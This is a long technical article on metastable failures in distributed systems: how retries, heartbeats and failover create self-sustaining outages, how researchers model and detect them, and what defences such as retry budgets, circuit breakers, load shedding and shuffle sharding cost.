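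The last of these is a gap in the proof as written, though it doesn't affect the server and retrier, whose potentials count requests. The first assumption is a more serious limit in practice. In the AWS outage, one program checked that its plan was new, but by the time it applied the plan, a faster program had installed a newer one. If the two programs had acted one after the other, the check would have rejected the old plan. No sequence of complete actions could have produced this result, so the theorem does not cover that part of the outage.

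### Workers that kept falling asleep

Farahbakhsh and colleagues also describe an unpublished incident at a large, unnamed gaming platform. A program called the cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers, called workers, active to handle players' requests. Each active worker regularly sent the manager a short message, called a heartbeat, to show that it was running. When a heartbeat did not arrive in time, the manager put that worker to sleep and woke an idle one.

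After some workers crashed, the number of active workers began to swing up and down, and it kept swinging after the crashed workers had recovered. The swings happened because overloaded workers missed their heartbeats and waking a worker took longer than putting one to sleep, two facts that nobody had connected. Neither program contained an obvious error, and lost messages and long queues played no part.

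Suppose ten workers share 900 units of load, and a worker misses heartbeats when it carries more than 100. Two crash, so the remaining eight carry about 113 each. The manager starts waking two replacements, but before they are ready, some of the eight miss heartbeats and the manager puts them to sleep. The others then carry even more load and miss heartbeats too. By the time the first two replacements start, all eight may be asleep, so the two have to carry 450 units each and also miss their heartbeats.

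In the theory, the workers' potential is the number of extra active workers needed to end the overload. The manager's potential is how far the number of workers it counts as active falls below its minimum. A missed heartbeat raises the manager's potential and a sleep command raises the workers', so the two form a loop. Waking a worker helps, but it takes effect too late.

The paper's redesigned manager wakes a replacement first and delays the sleep command. The delay has to satisfy

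sleep delay > waking time + heartbeat timeout.

If waking takes 30 seconds and the timeout is 10 seconds, the manager must wait more than 40 seconds. A delay of just over 30 seconds would be enough for one worker and its replacement. But another worker may time out up to 10 seconds later, and its replacement would then still be starting when the first worker went to sleep.

The new manager also tracks workers that are waking up, waiting to be put to sleep, or waiting for a replacement. Otherwise it might send a wake-up command to a worker that was already running, which would add no capacity.

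The designers of such a manager would only need to treat sleep commands as potentially harmful, keep them provisional, and let wake-up commands take effect first. They would not need to know that overload causes missed heartbeats. This is probably the paper's most useful result, because the heartbeat problem would have been hard to find before the incident.

The proof makes the problem easier than it is in practice by assuming that overload ends as soon as the minimum number of workers is active, that messages between the manager and workers arrive reliably, and that every crashed worker eventually recovers. The researchers also applied the new design to a model of the incident, not to the platform's own software.

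### What designers can check

The theorem can be used to rule out metastable failures without examining every state of the whole system. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combined states. Checking how each component affects each of the others involves at most 9,000 combinations, 100 for each of the 90 ordered pairs. Farahbakhsh and colleagues say that a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a design, could do these checks automatically. If the theorem's assumptions hold and the destabilizing actions form no loop, the design cannot have a metastable failure.

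If the destabilizing actions do form a loop, the system may still be stable. An action counts as destabilizing if it leaves a neighbour's positive potential unchanged in some state, even if it usually helps, so many harmless systems will contain loops. The designer of a system with a loop has to study the order of events or prove that the system recovers.

Sometimes a designer can remove the loop. When a cache loses its contents, the application may time out every slow database query and so have nothing to put back in the cache. The paper proposes that the application exempt some randomly chosen queries from the timeout. Their results would always reach the cache eventually, so it would keep filling as long as customers' requests were suitably spread across the stored items.

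The formal argument about the cache is less complete than the one about the server and retrier. Its compatibility check assumes that customers send fewer requests than the database can handle, but in the simulation that shows the failure, they send 40 per step to a database that can process 10. The components may well be compatible at that load, but the check as written doesn't cover it.

### The distance to production code

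To use the theory, engineers first have to reduce a real system to a small model that keeps only the messages, queues, timers and limits that matter. Farahbakhsh and colleagues built a programming language called Nyx to write such models. Their Nyx model of the gaming incident has 245 lines. Running 1,000 simulations of a 40-worker cluster took about three minutes, and the resulting diagram clearly showed the risk of oscillation. Production systems have tens of thousands of lines of code, and the relevant behaviour may be spread across programs that different teams maintain.

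Checking the model can find only the loops that the model includes. The paper cites an incident in which an air-conditioning failure caused a server to overheat. A program that protects servers from heat put it to sleep, but the load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and assigned it more work, which kept it hot. A model containing only requests and queues would miss this loop because it depends partly on room temperature.

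The method's proofs of recovery also apply only to shocks that end and that are of a kind the designer has specified. Farahbakhsh and colleagues expect research on these faults to resemble security research, where new kinds of attack keep exposing new weaknesses. They call their method "a modest first step" towards production software.

Alvaro and colleagues study similar server models more quantitatively, asking which settings allow a failure and how long recovery would take. In *CSnake*, Qian, Tan and Zhang (2026) look for self-sustaining failures by injecting faults into a system and piecing together how their effects spread.

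## Can engineers predict these failures before they happen?

The 2021 paper on metastable failures asks whether anyone can predict the next failure instead of explaining the last, and Brooker repeated the question in his review. Researchers can now show that a particular service will probably get stuck under particular conditions, but they can't yet predict when or how a large system will next go down.

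### Why ordinary tests miss them

Engineers already run stress tests, which put the real service under heavy load. The results are more trustworthy than those from any model, but Alvaro and colleagues say a single test can take a day or more to set up and run.

Isaacs and colleagues give two reasons why testing alone rarely finds these failures. First, whether a service gets stuck depends on its normal load, its timeout, the number of retries, the queue limit, and the size and length of the trigger. Ten values for each would give a million combinations, which would take more than 2,700 years to test at one a day. Second, requests arrive at random, so a service that recovers in one test may get stuck in the next with the same settings.

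Test conditions also differ from real ones. Microsoft's load tests, for example, had mostly used weaker machines than the gateways that failed. An AWS outage in July 2024, described by Qian and colleagues, happened only under a less obvious combination of conditions. A program managed many servers, each holding small portions of data. During a routine upgrade, it restarted some servers and moved their data elsewhere, but a bug made it put all the low-traffic portions on a few servers.

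Each server regularly reported on every portion of data it held. The reports from a few servers became so large that they arrived late, and the management system treated those servers as failed. It removed them and moved their data to others, which then sent oversized reports too.

To reproduce this, a test would have needed a great many portions on each server, each with little traffic. Qian and colleagues say that crashing one server would then have been enough to expose the problem. Developers rarely think of such a combination unless they already know about the bug.

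### Joining the results of small tests

Qian and colleagues built their tool, CSnake, to find such loops without needing a single test that meets every condition. It runs one of the developers' existing tests with and without an injected fault, such as a delay or an error, and compares the two runs. If fault A leads to fault B in one test, and B leads to A in another, the tool joins them into a possible loop. It also roughly checks whether the conditions in the two tests could occur together.

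One loop in HBase, an open-source database, took three tests to find:

1. A delay in assigning parts of tables to servers made some of the assignment requests fail.
2. In a test with only three servers, one such failure left the load balancer with fewer servers than it needed, so it stopped working properly.
3. When the load balancer failed, HBase kept retrying the assignments, which added to the work that had caused the delay.

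CSnake found 15 previously unknown failures of this kind in five open-source systems, two of which are versions of the same system. Developers have confirmed five of the failures and fixed two. A simpler method, which injected one fault and watched for it to recur in the same test, would have missed 11 of the 15. The researchers could run two existing tools, which disturb a system from outside, on only some of the systems. Those systems had five of the 15 failures, and the tools found none of them.

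The tool also raises many false alarms. It reported 121 groups of loops, of which 17 were real, including two duplicates. When the researchers allowed only one delay per loop, it reported 54, of which 16 were real. Most false alarms were effects developers already knew about and accepted, such as heavy reads and writes slowing each other down.

CSnake can show that a loop is possible, but working out how much load would trigger it requires a model of the load.

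### From a short program to a real service

Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom work at or with AWS, use a series of models, each more realistic but slower to run than the last. Their example is a server that can process 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Its queue holds up to 150 requests. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times.

With six attempts per request, this server's safe load is 10/6, or about 1.7 requests a second. At 5 requests a second it could get stuck, but the safe load doesn't show how large a surge would cause that or which setting to change.

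The engineer first describes the service in a short program of about eight lines. The program specifies the threads, queues, timeouts and retries, but replaces the service's actual work with a delay. The tools then work from that description:

| Tool | What it leaves out | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model | Individual requests and their timers | Milliseconds for a diagram, seconds to minutes for calculations |
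| Simulation | Real networks and processors | Minutes |
| Emulation | The service's actual work | Hours |
| Stress test | Nothing | Hours or more |

In a Markov model, a system moves at random between states, and the next move depends only on the current state. Here the state is two numbers, the queue length and the number of requests waiting to be retried. For each state, the tool draws an arrow in the direction the system is most likely to move.

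When the queue is short, the arrows point towards an empty queue. When about 40 requests are queued and at least 30 more are waiting to be retried, the arrows point towards longer queues and more retries. Processing 40 requests takes about four seconds on average, so some already miss the five-second timeout.

The model predicted that a server with a queue limit of 150 was unlikely to recover from a surge, but that it should recover with a limit of 35. This makes sense because the timeout is 5 seconds, and a full queue of 35 takes about 3.5 seconds to clear, while a full queue of 150 takes 15.

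Next, the researchers simulated both versions. They sent 5 requests a second for five minutes, 15 a second for ten minutes, and then 5 a second again for half an hour. The server with the shorter queue recovered. The other was still stuck at the end, although it could have cleared its queue in about 30 seconds without retries.

For the emulation, the researchers ran a dummy service on Amazon's cloud servers and communication software. It received real messages but slept instead of doing work. With a queue limit of 150, the service got stuck as predicted, but the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulation. They were still looking for the reason when they published.

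An engineer can use disagreements between neighbouring models to improve the simpler one. Once the models agree, the engineer can screen thousands of settings with the Markov model, check a few dozen in the simulator and stress-test only the most dangerous one.

So far, the published evidence for the method comes from an invented service. Isaacs and colleagues say fairly simple models have been enough to study a range of failures at AWS, but they report no stress-test results from a live service. They acknowledge that operators find little practical value in a model's prediction until a test on the real service confirms it.

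### How the mathematics identifies a lasting bad state

In the formal paper, Alvaro and colleagues use the server that handles 10 requests a second and receives 9.5, with a nine-second timeout and three retries. Let u be the number of requests in the system and v the number waiting to be retried. The model also needs r(u), the chance that a request arriving behind u others will time out. With λ for the rate of new requests and μ for the rate at which the server completes them, the main moves are:

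| Event | Change in u and v | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A new request arrives and will get an answer in time | u rises by 1 | λ × (1 − r(u)) |
| A new request arrives and will time out | Both rise by 1 | λ × r(u) |
| The server completes a request | u falls by 1 | μ |

Other moves cover clients that retry or give up, and happen more often the larger v is.

The server completes about 90 requests in nine seconds. By the paper's formula, a request that arrives behind 65 others has less than a 1% chance of timing out. The chance rises to about half behind 90 others and about 87% behind 100. A short queue therefore produces almost no retries and tends to stay short, while a very long one produces enough retries to stay long. A simple queue without retries can't keep itself long in this way, which may be why textbooks on queues covered metastability so little.

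To define metastability, the researchers choose a set D of states where the system might linger, here an empty queue and a full one. For each state in D, they calculate the chance that the system, once it leaves, reaches the other one before it returns. They call this the escape probability. For each state outside D, they calculate the chance that the system reaches D before it returns to where it was. If the model has |S| states in total, the system is metastable when

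|S| × (largest escape probability in D) / (smallest chance of reaching D from outside)

is much less than 1. In other words, the system quickly ends up either nearly empty or nearly full, and then rarely changes from one to the other. A full queue will always empty eventually in this model, but the expected wait may be far too long to be of any use.

Expected recovery times are hard to compute accurately in the dangerous range, so the researchers also use eigenvalues. These numbers, calculated from the table of transition rates, describe how quickly the effect of the system's starting state fades.

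Suppose a system has only two states, working and stuck. It gets stuck at a rate of 0.001 times an hour and recovers at a rate of 0.1 times an hour, so a failure lasts ten hours on average. Ignoring sign, the eigenvalues of its transition-rate matrix are 0 and 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.101. Every model of this type has a zero eigenvalue. If a second eigenvalue is also close to zero compared with the thousands of requests the server handles each hour, it indicates that some other state lasts a long time. Here, one divided by 0.101 is 9.9 hours, close to the ten-hour average.

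In the server example, the second eigenvalue is close to zero at 9.5 requests a second but not at 8. When the researchers varied one setting at a time, they found metastable behaviour at loads between about 9 and 10.5 requests a second, and at timeouts between 5 and 10 seconds. The server drifts back to an empty queue at lower loads and towards a full one at higher loads, which is an ordinary overload.

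The exact tipping point is less certain. The paper gives it as about 100 queued requests in one passage and about 65 in another, while the predicted recovery time rises sharply at around 75.

### What the predictions were compared with

Alvaro and colleagues compared their model with their own simulator, not with measurements from a live service. The first version matched the simulator poorly, so they adjusted two settings to fit 200 simulation runs, half of which started with an empty queue and half with a full one. The best fit had a load of 9.43 requests a second instead of 9.5, and a timeout of 10.54 seconds instead of 9.

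After this adjustment, the average queue lengths matched closely. However, the comparison used the same two starting points as the fitting, so it provides little evidence of how well the model works from other starting points. The model did correctly predict the server's quick recovery at 8 requests a second.

A second example shows that the arrow diagrams can mislead. Two servers work in a chain, and the second can handle 2.8 requests a second but normally receives only 0.5. The diagram looks stable at first glance, but the calculated time for the system to settle into its long-run behaviour is about 10 million seconds, or 116 days. That figure isn't a literal forecast, especially as the paper reports no simulation of this pair, but it is a strong warning that the servers could get stuck.

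### Running two copies side by side

Haeberlen and five co-authors wanted a test that would work for failures nobody had seen yet. Their model represents only the work moving through a system, as identical tokens, and leaves out what the system computes. In each round, some parts of the system create tokens, and others hold, copy or remove them.

In this model, a state is metastable if the system can reach it and its effects on the output can keep recurring forever. The definition compares two identical copies of the system, one starting empty and the other starting in that state, with both receiving the same input from then on. The state is metastable if some unending input makes their outputs differ infinitely many times.

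The test for such states has four steps:

1. List every state that the system can reach from empty.
2. For each one, run a copy from that state alongside a copy that starts empty, and follow every possible input.
3. Stop following an input if the two copies reach the same state, because they will behave identically from then on.
4. Look for a repeating cycle in which the outputs differ at least once.

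In the paper's retry example, the test finds the failure because the copy that starts after a burst of ten requests keeps producing answers forever, while the copy that starts empty produces none.

But the test also finds states that hardly count as failures. Suppose a system has four requests waiting and then starts to receive four new ones every other round. The small backlog causes a few extra retries forever, although three consecutive rounds without new requests would clear it. The paper calls such states weakly metastable and reserves "strongly metastable" for those that no later input can undo.

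The number of states is a bigger obstacle. The three queues in the retry example have at most 176 combined states (11 × 4 × 4), and two copies of the example have about 31,000 pairs of states. Ten queues that each hold up to 100 requests have more than 100 billion billion states. Haeberlen and his co-authors call their examples toys. They suggest building models automatically from the diagnostic data that companies already collect, but have not yet shown that this works.

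### Are retry storms only a small part?

The same paper argues that earlier research focused too much on load spikes, lost capacity and retry storms. Its authors say these are "at most a small part" of the range of metastable behaviour, based on their experience with a very large system they don't name. Haeberlen works at both the gaming company Roblox and the University of Pennsylvania.

They propose a broader pattern in which a trigger can be any finite sequence of inputs, and a feedback loop preserves its effect. In one of their examples, a large enough spike makes the output rise every second round forever. They say they have seen such oscillations in their own data centres. In another, the trigger is five requests followed by four. A third system goes into a runaway loop after an input of five, while an input of ten permanently lowers its output. A stress test that used only the larger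 input would miss the runaway loop.

The objection is hard to assess because the paper gives no count of the failures its authors have seen. Retries were involved in about half the incidents that Huang and colleagues collected, but an oscillation that wastes some capacity for an hour might never appear in a public report.

Isaacs and colleagues also disagree in part. In their experience, failures that do not obviously involve queues, such as slow error handling, can usually be modelled as if they did. But they have mainly studied services that answer requests, so both groups may be right about their own systems.

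There is good evidence that the loops are varied, even if retry storms turn out to make up more than a small share of them. The loop in the AWS outage of July 2024 involved oversized status reports, and the one in the gaming incident that Farahbakhsh and colleagues analysed involved missed heartbeats and sleep commands. An engineer could correctly show that a service is safe from retry storms and still miss loops like these.

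### What AWS could have predicted

Isaacs and colleagues presented their method in May 2025 and said they aimed to rule out metastable failures in every service AWS manages. Five months later, the programs that manage EC2's physical servers got stuck trying to replace expired leases.

The method covers this kind of failure. A good model of those programs could probably have shown that they would get stuck if a huge number of leases expired at once. But somebody would have had to pick those programs out of all the services at AWS and think of that trigger. Even then, the model could not have predicted when the failure would happen, because the leases expired after two other programs had emptied DynamoDB's address record.

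Modelling every combination in advance isn't practical either. Isaacs and colleagues simulated up to three dependent services at a time. A company with 200 services has about 1.3 million groups of three. Most of those groups can be ignored because the services never affect one another, but engineers don't always know which services do. *Dealing with Metastability*, the slides for a 2025 university course, describes judging whether a system is vulnerable as an open problem that still takes a lot of manual analysis.

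Engineers can currently predict whether a modelled service would get stuck under stated conditions, but not when the next outage in a whole system will happen or what form it will take. Isaacs and colleagues list accurately predicting triggers and recovery times among their next steps.

A conditional prediction can still help once an outage has begun. AWS engineers had to improvise during the October 2025 outage. With a model prepared in advance, they could have estimated how far to cut the load and how long recovery would take.

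## Which defences keep a failure contained, and what do they cost?

Engineers can limit the damage from an overload even if they can't predict it. According to Google's *Managing Load*, the company has found no single method that keeps load stable, so it combines several. A payment request in the shop would be subject to retry limits, then a deadline, a circuit breaker, load shedding at the server, and finally the division of servers into cells.

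### A budget for retries

Google's clients give up on a request after three attempts. If a data centre is rejecting most of its traffic, retries can still raise the load to just under three times the original. Google therefore also lets each client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests, which keeps the load to about 1.1 times the original.

With four attempts at each payment, the shop's 800 payments a second could become 3,200. A 10% retry budget would limit this to 880, below the capacity of 1,000. The highest load at which retries can't keep the service overloaded rises from 250 payments a second to about 909 (1,000 / 1.1), so the shop would be safe from retry storms without buying more servers. If three layers of services each keep to a 10% budget, retries multiply the load by at most 1.33 (1.1³) instead of 64 (4³).

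The retry budget lets more requests fail when the failures have nothing to do with load. Suppose a bad network link makes half of all attempts fail. Out of 100 payments, 50 fail at first. The budget allows ten retries, of which five succeed, so 45 customers get an error, compared with about six if each payment could be attempted up to four times.

Clients often enforce such a budget with a token bucket. Each successful call might add a tenth of a token and each retry removes a whole one, so a client can retry freely while most calls succeed but runs out of tokens during an outage. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated this and found that it works less well when many small clients share the traffic, because each starts with a full bucket and sends too few requests to empty it. If each bucket holds ten tokens, ten clients can send 100 retries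 before the limit takes effect, and 1,000 clients can send 10,000.

A minimum retry allowance has a similar weakness. *Retry Budgets* (Oliver, 2016) describes the default in Finagle, Twitter's library for calls between services, which lets a client retry 20% of its requests plus a minimum of ten a second. If 80 copies of checkout each send ten payments a second, each copy may make 12 retries a second. In an outage, the 800 payments a second could become 1,760 requests a second, well above capacity.

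Google also tries to ensure that only the layer directly above a failing service retries. Each request carries a count of earlier attempts. If many of the requests reaching an overloaded server are retries, other servers are probably overloaded too, so the server returns an "overloaded; don't retry" error. The layers above then pass the error up without retrying. This works only for software that follows the rule, so it doesn't stop customers from sending more requests by refreshing the page.

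### Why backoff may only postpone the load

Exponential backoff makes a client wait longer after each failure. Clients usually add a random element, called jitter, so that those that failed together don't all return together. Cooperative Computing Lab's *Exponential Backoff in Distributed Systems* recommends a delay of

min(R × T × 2^N, M),

where T is the initial timeout, M is the longest delay allowed and R is a random number between 1 and 2. If N counts the retries already made and T is one second, the first retry comes after one to two seconds, the next after two to four, and so on up to M.

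Backoff with jitter works well for short spikes because it spreads the retries over a quieter period. But Brooker (2022) argues in *What is Backoff For?* that backoff helps with a long overload only if it reduces the total work.

In the sale, 1,200 customers a second try to pay and the service can process 1,000. If checkout waits eight seconds before a retry, that retry arrives alongside 1,200 new payments, because earlier failures don't slow the arrival of new customers. Each payment still leads to as many attempts as it would without the wait, so the load eventually settles at the same 2,770 requests a second. In Brooker's simulation of a very large number of clients, backoff also made almost no difference to the extra traffic.

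Backoff does reduce the load when a small group of clients each send one request at a time. Suppose the 1,200 payments come from 120 programs, each sending ten a second. A program that pauses for one second sends ten fewer requests, because it doesn't start the next payment until it has finished with the last. If 20 of the programs are pausing at any moment, the load falls to 1,000 requests a second. Brooker points out that backoff works in TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, for the same reason. But a program that starts a new thread for every call doesn't wait for the last one to finish, so it behaves like many separate clients.

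Postponing retries can also help when the original demand is below capacity, because the server will have room for them later. This is why backoff ended the failure in the model of the server and the retrier. But the postponed retries amount to a hidden queue, and Brooker warns that working through it can delay recovery.

### Deadlines that travel with the request

Limiting retries does nothing about the requests already in the queue, whose clients may have given up. If each request carries the time by which its sender needs an answer, a server can drop the expired ones. In Google's example, service B had two seconds left when it called service C with a new 20-second deadline. If B had given C only the remaining two seconds, C would have dropped the request.

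Checking how much time a request has left before starting it breaks the loop in which a server spends all its time on answers nobody is waiting for. But the server has to check that enough time remains to finish the request. If a payment takes 0.1 seconds and the server starts it with 0.05 seconds left, the answer is late and the work is wasted. With a steady queue of such requests, goodput could still be zero.

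The length of the deadline is a compromise too. The front end that waited 100 seconds for a broken database ran out of threads because its deadline was far too long. A very short deadline would have freed the threads but also cut off slow requests that were about to succeed, and clients might have retried those.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is client software that counts recent failed calls to a service. When the count passes a threshold, it stops all calls to that service and immediately returns an error instead. This keeps the client's threads from being tied up waiting and reduces the load on the service. A circuit breaker is useful when the client can work without the service, as when a shop can show a product page without recommendations.

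Circuit breakers are hard to use well in large systems, which often fail only in part. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, gives the example of a database split alphabetically into three parts, where a rush of sign-ups overloads the part for A to H. If the breaker trips, customers in the other two parts lose a service that was working for them, and if it doesn't, it is no help. To do better, the client would have to predict which calls will succeed, but it usually has too little information about the inside of the database.

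The front end with the broken database has the same problem. Only 5% of its requests can't finish, so a breaker set to trip at 10% wouldn't trip, and those requests would use up the threads. One set to trip at 4% would stop every call to the database, including the 95% that would have worked.

IEEE Computer Society adds that switching between two modes makes a system hard to test, and that a circuit breaker can prolong an outage by cutting off a service that could still do some work. In the sale, the payment service completes 1,000 of 1,200 payments each second, so about 17% fail. If breakers throughout checkout were set to trip at a 10% failure rate, they would all trip, and completed payments would fall from 1,000 a second to none.

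Some engineers suggested to Brooker that a breaker should stop only retries and always let first attempts through, which avoids this outcome. He compared that design with the token bucket. With 100 clients, the breakers started tripping at about half the intended failure rate, because each client estimated the failure rate from its own small sample. With more and smaller clients, they tripped so readily that clients hardly retried. The token bucket instead allowed too many retries. The bucket seems the better default for a service with a few busy clients, because it changes gradually, though it allows some extra load during an outage.

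### Refusing work at the server

Load shedding, or refusing some requests quickly, prevents the long queue that makes every answer late. Instead of returning an error, a server can also give an answer that takes less work to produce. Google's examples are searching only part of the data and using a local copy that may be out of date.

An overloaded server has to choose which requests to refuse. Google labels each request with one of four levels of importance, and its servers refuse the least important first. When a service calls another to answer a request, the new call gets the same label. Search suggestions that appear while someone types are urgent but unimportant, so a server can drop them early. A server can also serve new requests before retries.

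Brooker is sceptical of prioritising requests in general. In his review of the 2021 paper, he writes that in many systems the requests depend on one another in ways that give no clear order, or the business dislikes the order engineers propose. He also dislikes rules that apply only during an overload, because systems that change their behaviour under stress are hard to reason about.

Google also gives each internal customer a limit. In its example, a service has 10,000 processors, and Gmail and Calendar may each use 4,000, Android 3,000 and Google+ 2,000. These limits add up to 13,000. Google accepts this because customers are unlikely to reach their limits at the same time. If they did, the limits alone would not protect the service.

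Since refusing a request takes some work, Google's clients also hold requests back themselves. Each client counts the requests it tried to make in the last two minutes and how many of them the server accepted. It then drops each new request with probability

max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1)).

Google usually sets K to 2. Suppose a payment service can process 1,000 payments a second when it refuses none, and refusing a payment takes a third of the work of processing one. If checkout tries to send 4,000 payments a second and the service accepts 750, checkout drops about 62% of them and sends 1,500, twice the number accepted. The service processes 750 and refuses 750, which uses its full capacity (750 + 750/3 = 1,000). With K at 1.1, it would refuse only one payment for every ten it accepted and could process about 968 a second.

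Google generally prefers the higher setting despite the extra waste, because clients find out sooner when the server changes how much it accepts. The method works less well for clients that send requests only occasionally, because they have too little history.

### Giving each customer two of eight workers

A customer's request can sometimes crash a server. If the customer's software retries the request on other servers, it can crash all of them. Cells prevent this by restricting each customer to a few servers.

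Suppose a service has eight workers, which may be servers, queues or databases. With four fixed cells of two workers each, a customer who disables a cell takes down a quarter of all customers. AWS needed something better when it was building a highly reliable DNS service with modest resources, and AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle sharding* describes the solution. In shuffle sharding, each customer gets a combination of workers drawn from the whole set. Eight workers make

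8 × 7 / 2 = 28

different pairs. If customers are spread evenly over the pairs and one of them disables both of its workers, the others fare as follows:

| Workers in common with that customer | Pairs | Share of customers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 3.6% | No service |
| One | 12 | 42.9% | One worker left |
| None | 15 | 53.6% | Both workers still running |

If each customer is assigned two of eight workers and one customer disables both of its own, only one customer in 28 loses service completely. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) notes that this is seven times better than with fixed cells. An article on the AWS Architecture Blog gives the figure as 1 in 56 because it counts every pair twice, once in each order. For four workers per customer it gives 1 in 1,680, which should be 1 in 70 for the same reason. With four workers each,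 a customer could also disable half of the eight workers, and 69 of the 70 possible combinations include at least one of those.

The method works better with more workers. In an example for Lambda, AWS gives each customer two of 100 queues. There are 4,950 possible pairs, so the chance that two customers share the same pair is 0.02%.

The 43% of customers with one worker left keep their service only if their software retries on that worker and it has spare capacity. If each pair sends the same amount of traffic, split evenly, the six surviving workers each get 29% more traffic than before. They can absorb this only if they normally run below about 78% of capacity. Above that, the overload spreads to customers who share no workers with the customer who caused it.

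Small fixed cells need even more spare capacity. A speaker at Conf42 (2021) pointed out that a cell of two servers loses half its capacity when one fails. Each server therefore has to run below 50% of its capacity to be safe, compared with 87.5% for eight servers that share all the work. Shuffle sharding avoids most of the need for this extra capacity because all seven other servers share the failed server's traffic.

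Cells do not help if all the workers contain the same defect or depend on the same broken service. Cells also need barriers that stop failures from spreading, and those between Microsoft's gateway regions did not. Other defences can also defeat this isolation. Brooker notes that a circuit breaker may treat one cell's failure as a failure of the whole service and cut off the customers in all the other cells.

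### Bringing the system back

When a system is already stuck, engineers have to cut the load, clear the queues and then let traffic back in gradually. Suppose the payment service has 3,000 requests waiting and is receiving 3,200 attempts a second from 800 customers. The engineers limit the shop's front end to 200 customers a second. Even if checkout tries each payment four times, the service receives only 800 requests a second, so the backlog shrinks by at least 200 a second and is gone within 15 seconds. Answers then arrive in time, the retries stop, and the load falls to 200 requests a second.

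The service could in principle now take all 800 customers a second, but people who were turned away earlier may also come back. If the front end has been turning away 600 people a second for ten minutes, 360,000 have failed to pay. If a tenth of them try again during the next minute, they add 600 payments a second, for a total of 1,400. Admitting 400 customers a second at first, and then more as long as the queue stays short, avoids starting the failure again. Slack's engineers relaxed their limit too far and had to tighten it a second time.

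Operators also need to restore traffic slowly when a cache is empty, because every request then goes to the database. The database could answer 300 queries a second, so 300 requests a second is a safe starting rate, and operators can raise the limit as the cache fills. They can reduce the problem by always sending a little traffic to every group of servers, which keeps their caches in use.

*Addressing failures*, an outline of Google's chapter on cascading failures, lists other immediate steps, including adding servers, restarting them, stopping background jobs, blocking harmful requests and preventing health checks from shutting down servers. Restarting a server empties its queue at once but may also empty its cache. Adding servers is slow to help against retries, because the payment service would need 32 servers just to keep up with 3,200 attempts a second.

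Cutting the load means refusing most customers, which must be a hard decision for a company whose site is already failing. But the service in the example was completing almost no payments, and even the first limit would raise that to 200 a second.

### Bugs in the retry code

All this assumes that the defences work as intended. In *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024) studied 70 reports of retry bugs, dated April 2018 to November 2023, in eight open-source Java applications, including Hadoop, Kafka and Elasticsearch. Developers had confirmed each bug and fixed it or prepared a fix.

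| Question the code got wrong | Bugs | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to retry | 25 | Retrying an error that can never succeed, or giving up on a brief one |
| When and how often to retry | 23 | No pause between attempts, or a faulty or missing limit |
| How to retry | 22 | Leaving half-finished work behind, so that the next attempt fails |

HDFS, a storage system, stopped retrying only when the number of attempts equalled the configured maximum, so a negative maximum caused endless retries. Elasticsearch treated a cancelled job as a temporary failure and kept trying to save its results. Developers had rated 80% of the 70 bugs as major or worse.

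Ordinary tests rarely catch such bugs, because the errors that lead to retries almost never occur during testing. The researchers built a tool called Wasabi that reruns developers' existing tests with artificial errors. It causes an error once to check that the program recovers properly, and then up to 100 times to check that the program pauses between retries and eventually stops retrying. Wasabi also uses the language model GPT-4 to look for retry code that lacks pauses or limits, and a conventional program, CodeQL, to find errors that the code retries in some places but not in others.

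Wasabi reported 191 problems in a slightly different set of eight applications. The researchers judged 109 of them to be real bugs, all previously unknown:

| Method | Reports | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests with artificial errors | 63 | 42 | 21 |
| GPT-4 reading the source code | 139 | 79 | 60 |
| CodeQL comparing how the code treats each error | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The tests and GPT-4 found 20 of the same bugs, so the rows add up to more than the totals. GPT-4 tended to overlook retry code in large files, while the tests missed code that no existing test ran. Neither is good at finding places where developers should have added retries but didn't.

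The sample came from searching bug trackers for words such as "retry", so it can't show how common these bugs are. Still, the bugs are evidence that a team can decide on a sensible limit without that limit taking effect in its software. The new bugs, more than 100 of them, were in mature, widely used software.

### Do the defences cause the big outages?

Lorin Hochstein, a reliability engineer who studies incident reports, thinks this problem goes well beyond retries. In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017), he proposed that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either an engineer's attempt to fix a smaller problem or unexpected behaviour in a part whose main purpose is to improve reliability.

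He gave three examples from AWS. In 2012, a program that monitored the health of storage servers had a memory leak. In 2015, healthy DynamoDB storage servers took themselves out of service. In 2017, an engineer was investigating a slow billing system when the storage service S3 went down. He later added a Cloudflare outage, discussed in *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*. That outage began in the system that protects customers' websites from malicious bots.

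In 2026, Hochstein explained the reasoning more fully, basing it on Ashby's Law, a principle from the study of control systems that says a controller has to become more complex to handle more situations. Retries, failover, health checks and circuit breakers let a system survive failures that would once have needed an engineer, but the added complexity creates new ways to fail.

Autoscaling adds servers as load rises. In a GitHub outage, a helper program running alongside a service reached its limit, but autoscaling did not add capacity correctly because its rule measured only the load on the service itself. Hochstein points out that every service needs its own rule, and that the team writing it probably has no autoscaling expert.

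Much of the public evidence supports him. Retries sustained about half of the metastable failures that Huang and colleagues found. Rerouting spread Microsoft's outage, and AWS's load balancers recovered in October 2025 only after engineers turned off automatic failover.

However, incident reports are a poor way to measure whether these mechanisms do more harm than good. Suppose each of the shop's ten payment servers crashes once a month and takes half an hour to repair. Without failover, a tenth of payments would fail during each repair. With 120 crashes a year, that is equivalent to six hours of complete outage. Now suppose failover prevents all of this but causes one five-hour outage every ten years, or half an hour a year on average. Failover has cut the losses by more than 90%, but the only public incident report would be about the outage it caused.

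Hochstein's conjecture would probably hold even if every defence were well worth having, because once the defences deal with the ordinary failures, the incidents that remain are mostly ones that got past the defences or started in them. The conjecture is also hard to test. Hochstein chose his examples himself, and almost any large outage will involve a part that exists for reliability, because modern systems have so many of them.

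Hochstein calls the added complexity a trade-off and does not suggest removing the defences. In an InfoQ interview, he made the milder claim that adding reliability often adds complexity. He concludes that companies should get better at responding to incidents. *Incident Response Isn't Enough* (Brooker, 2021) warns against relying on post-incident reports as the best or only way to improve reliability.

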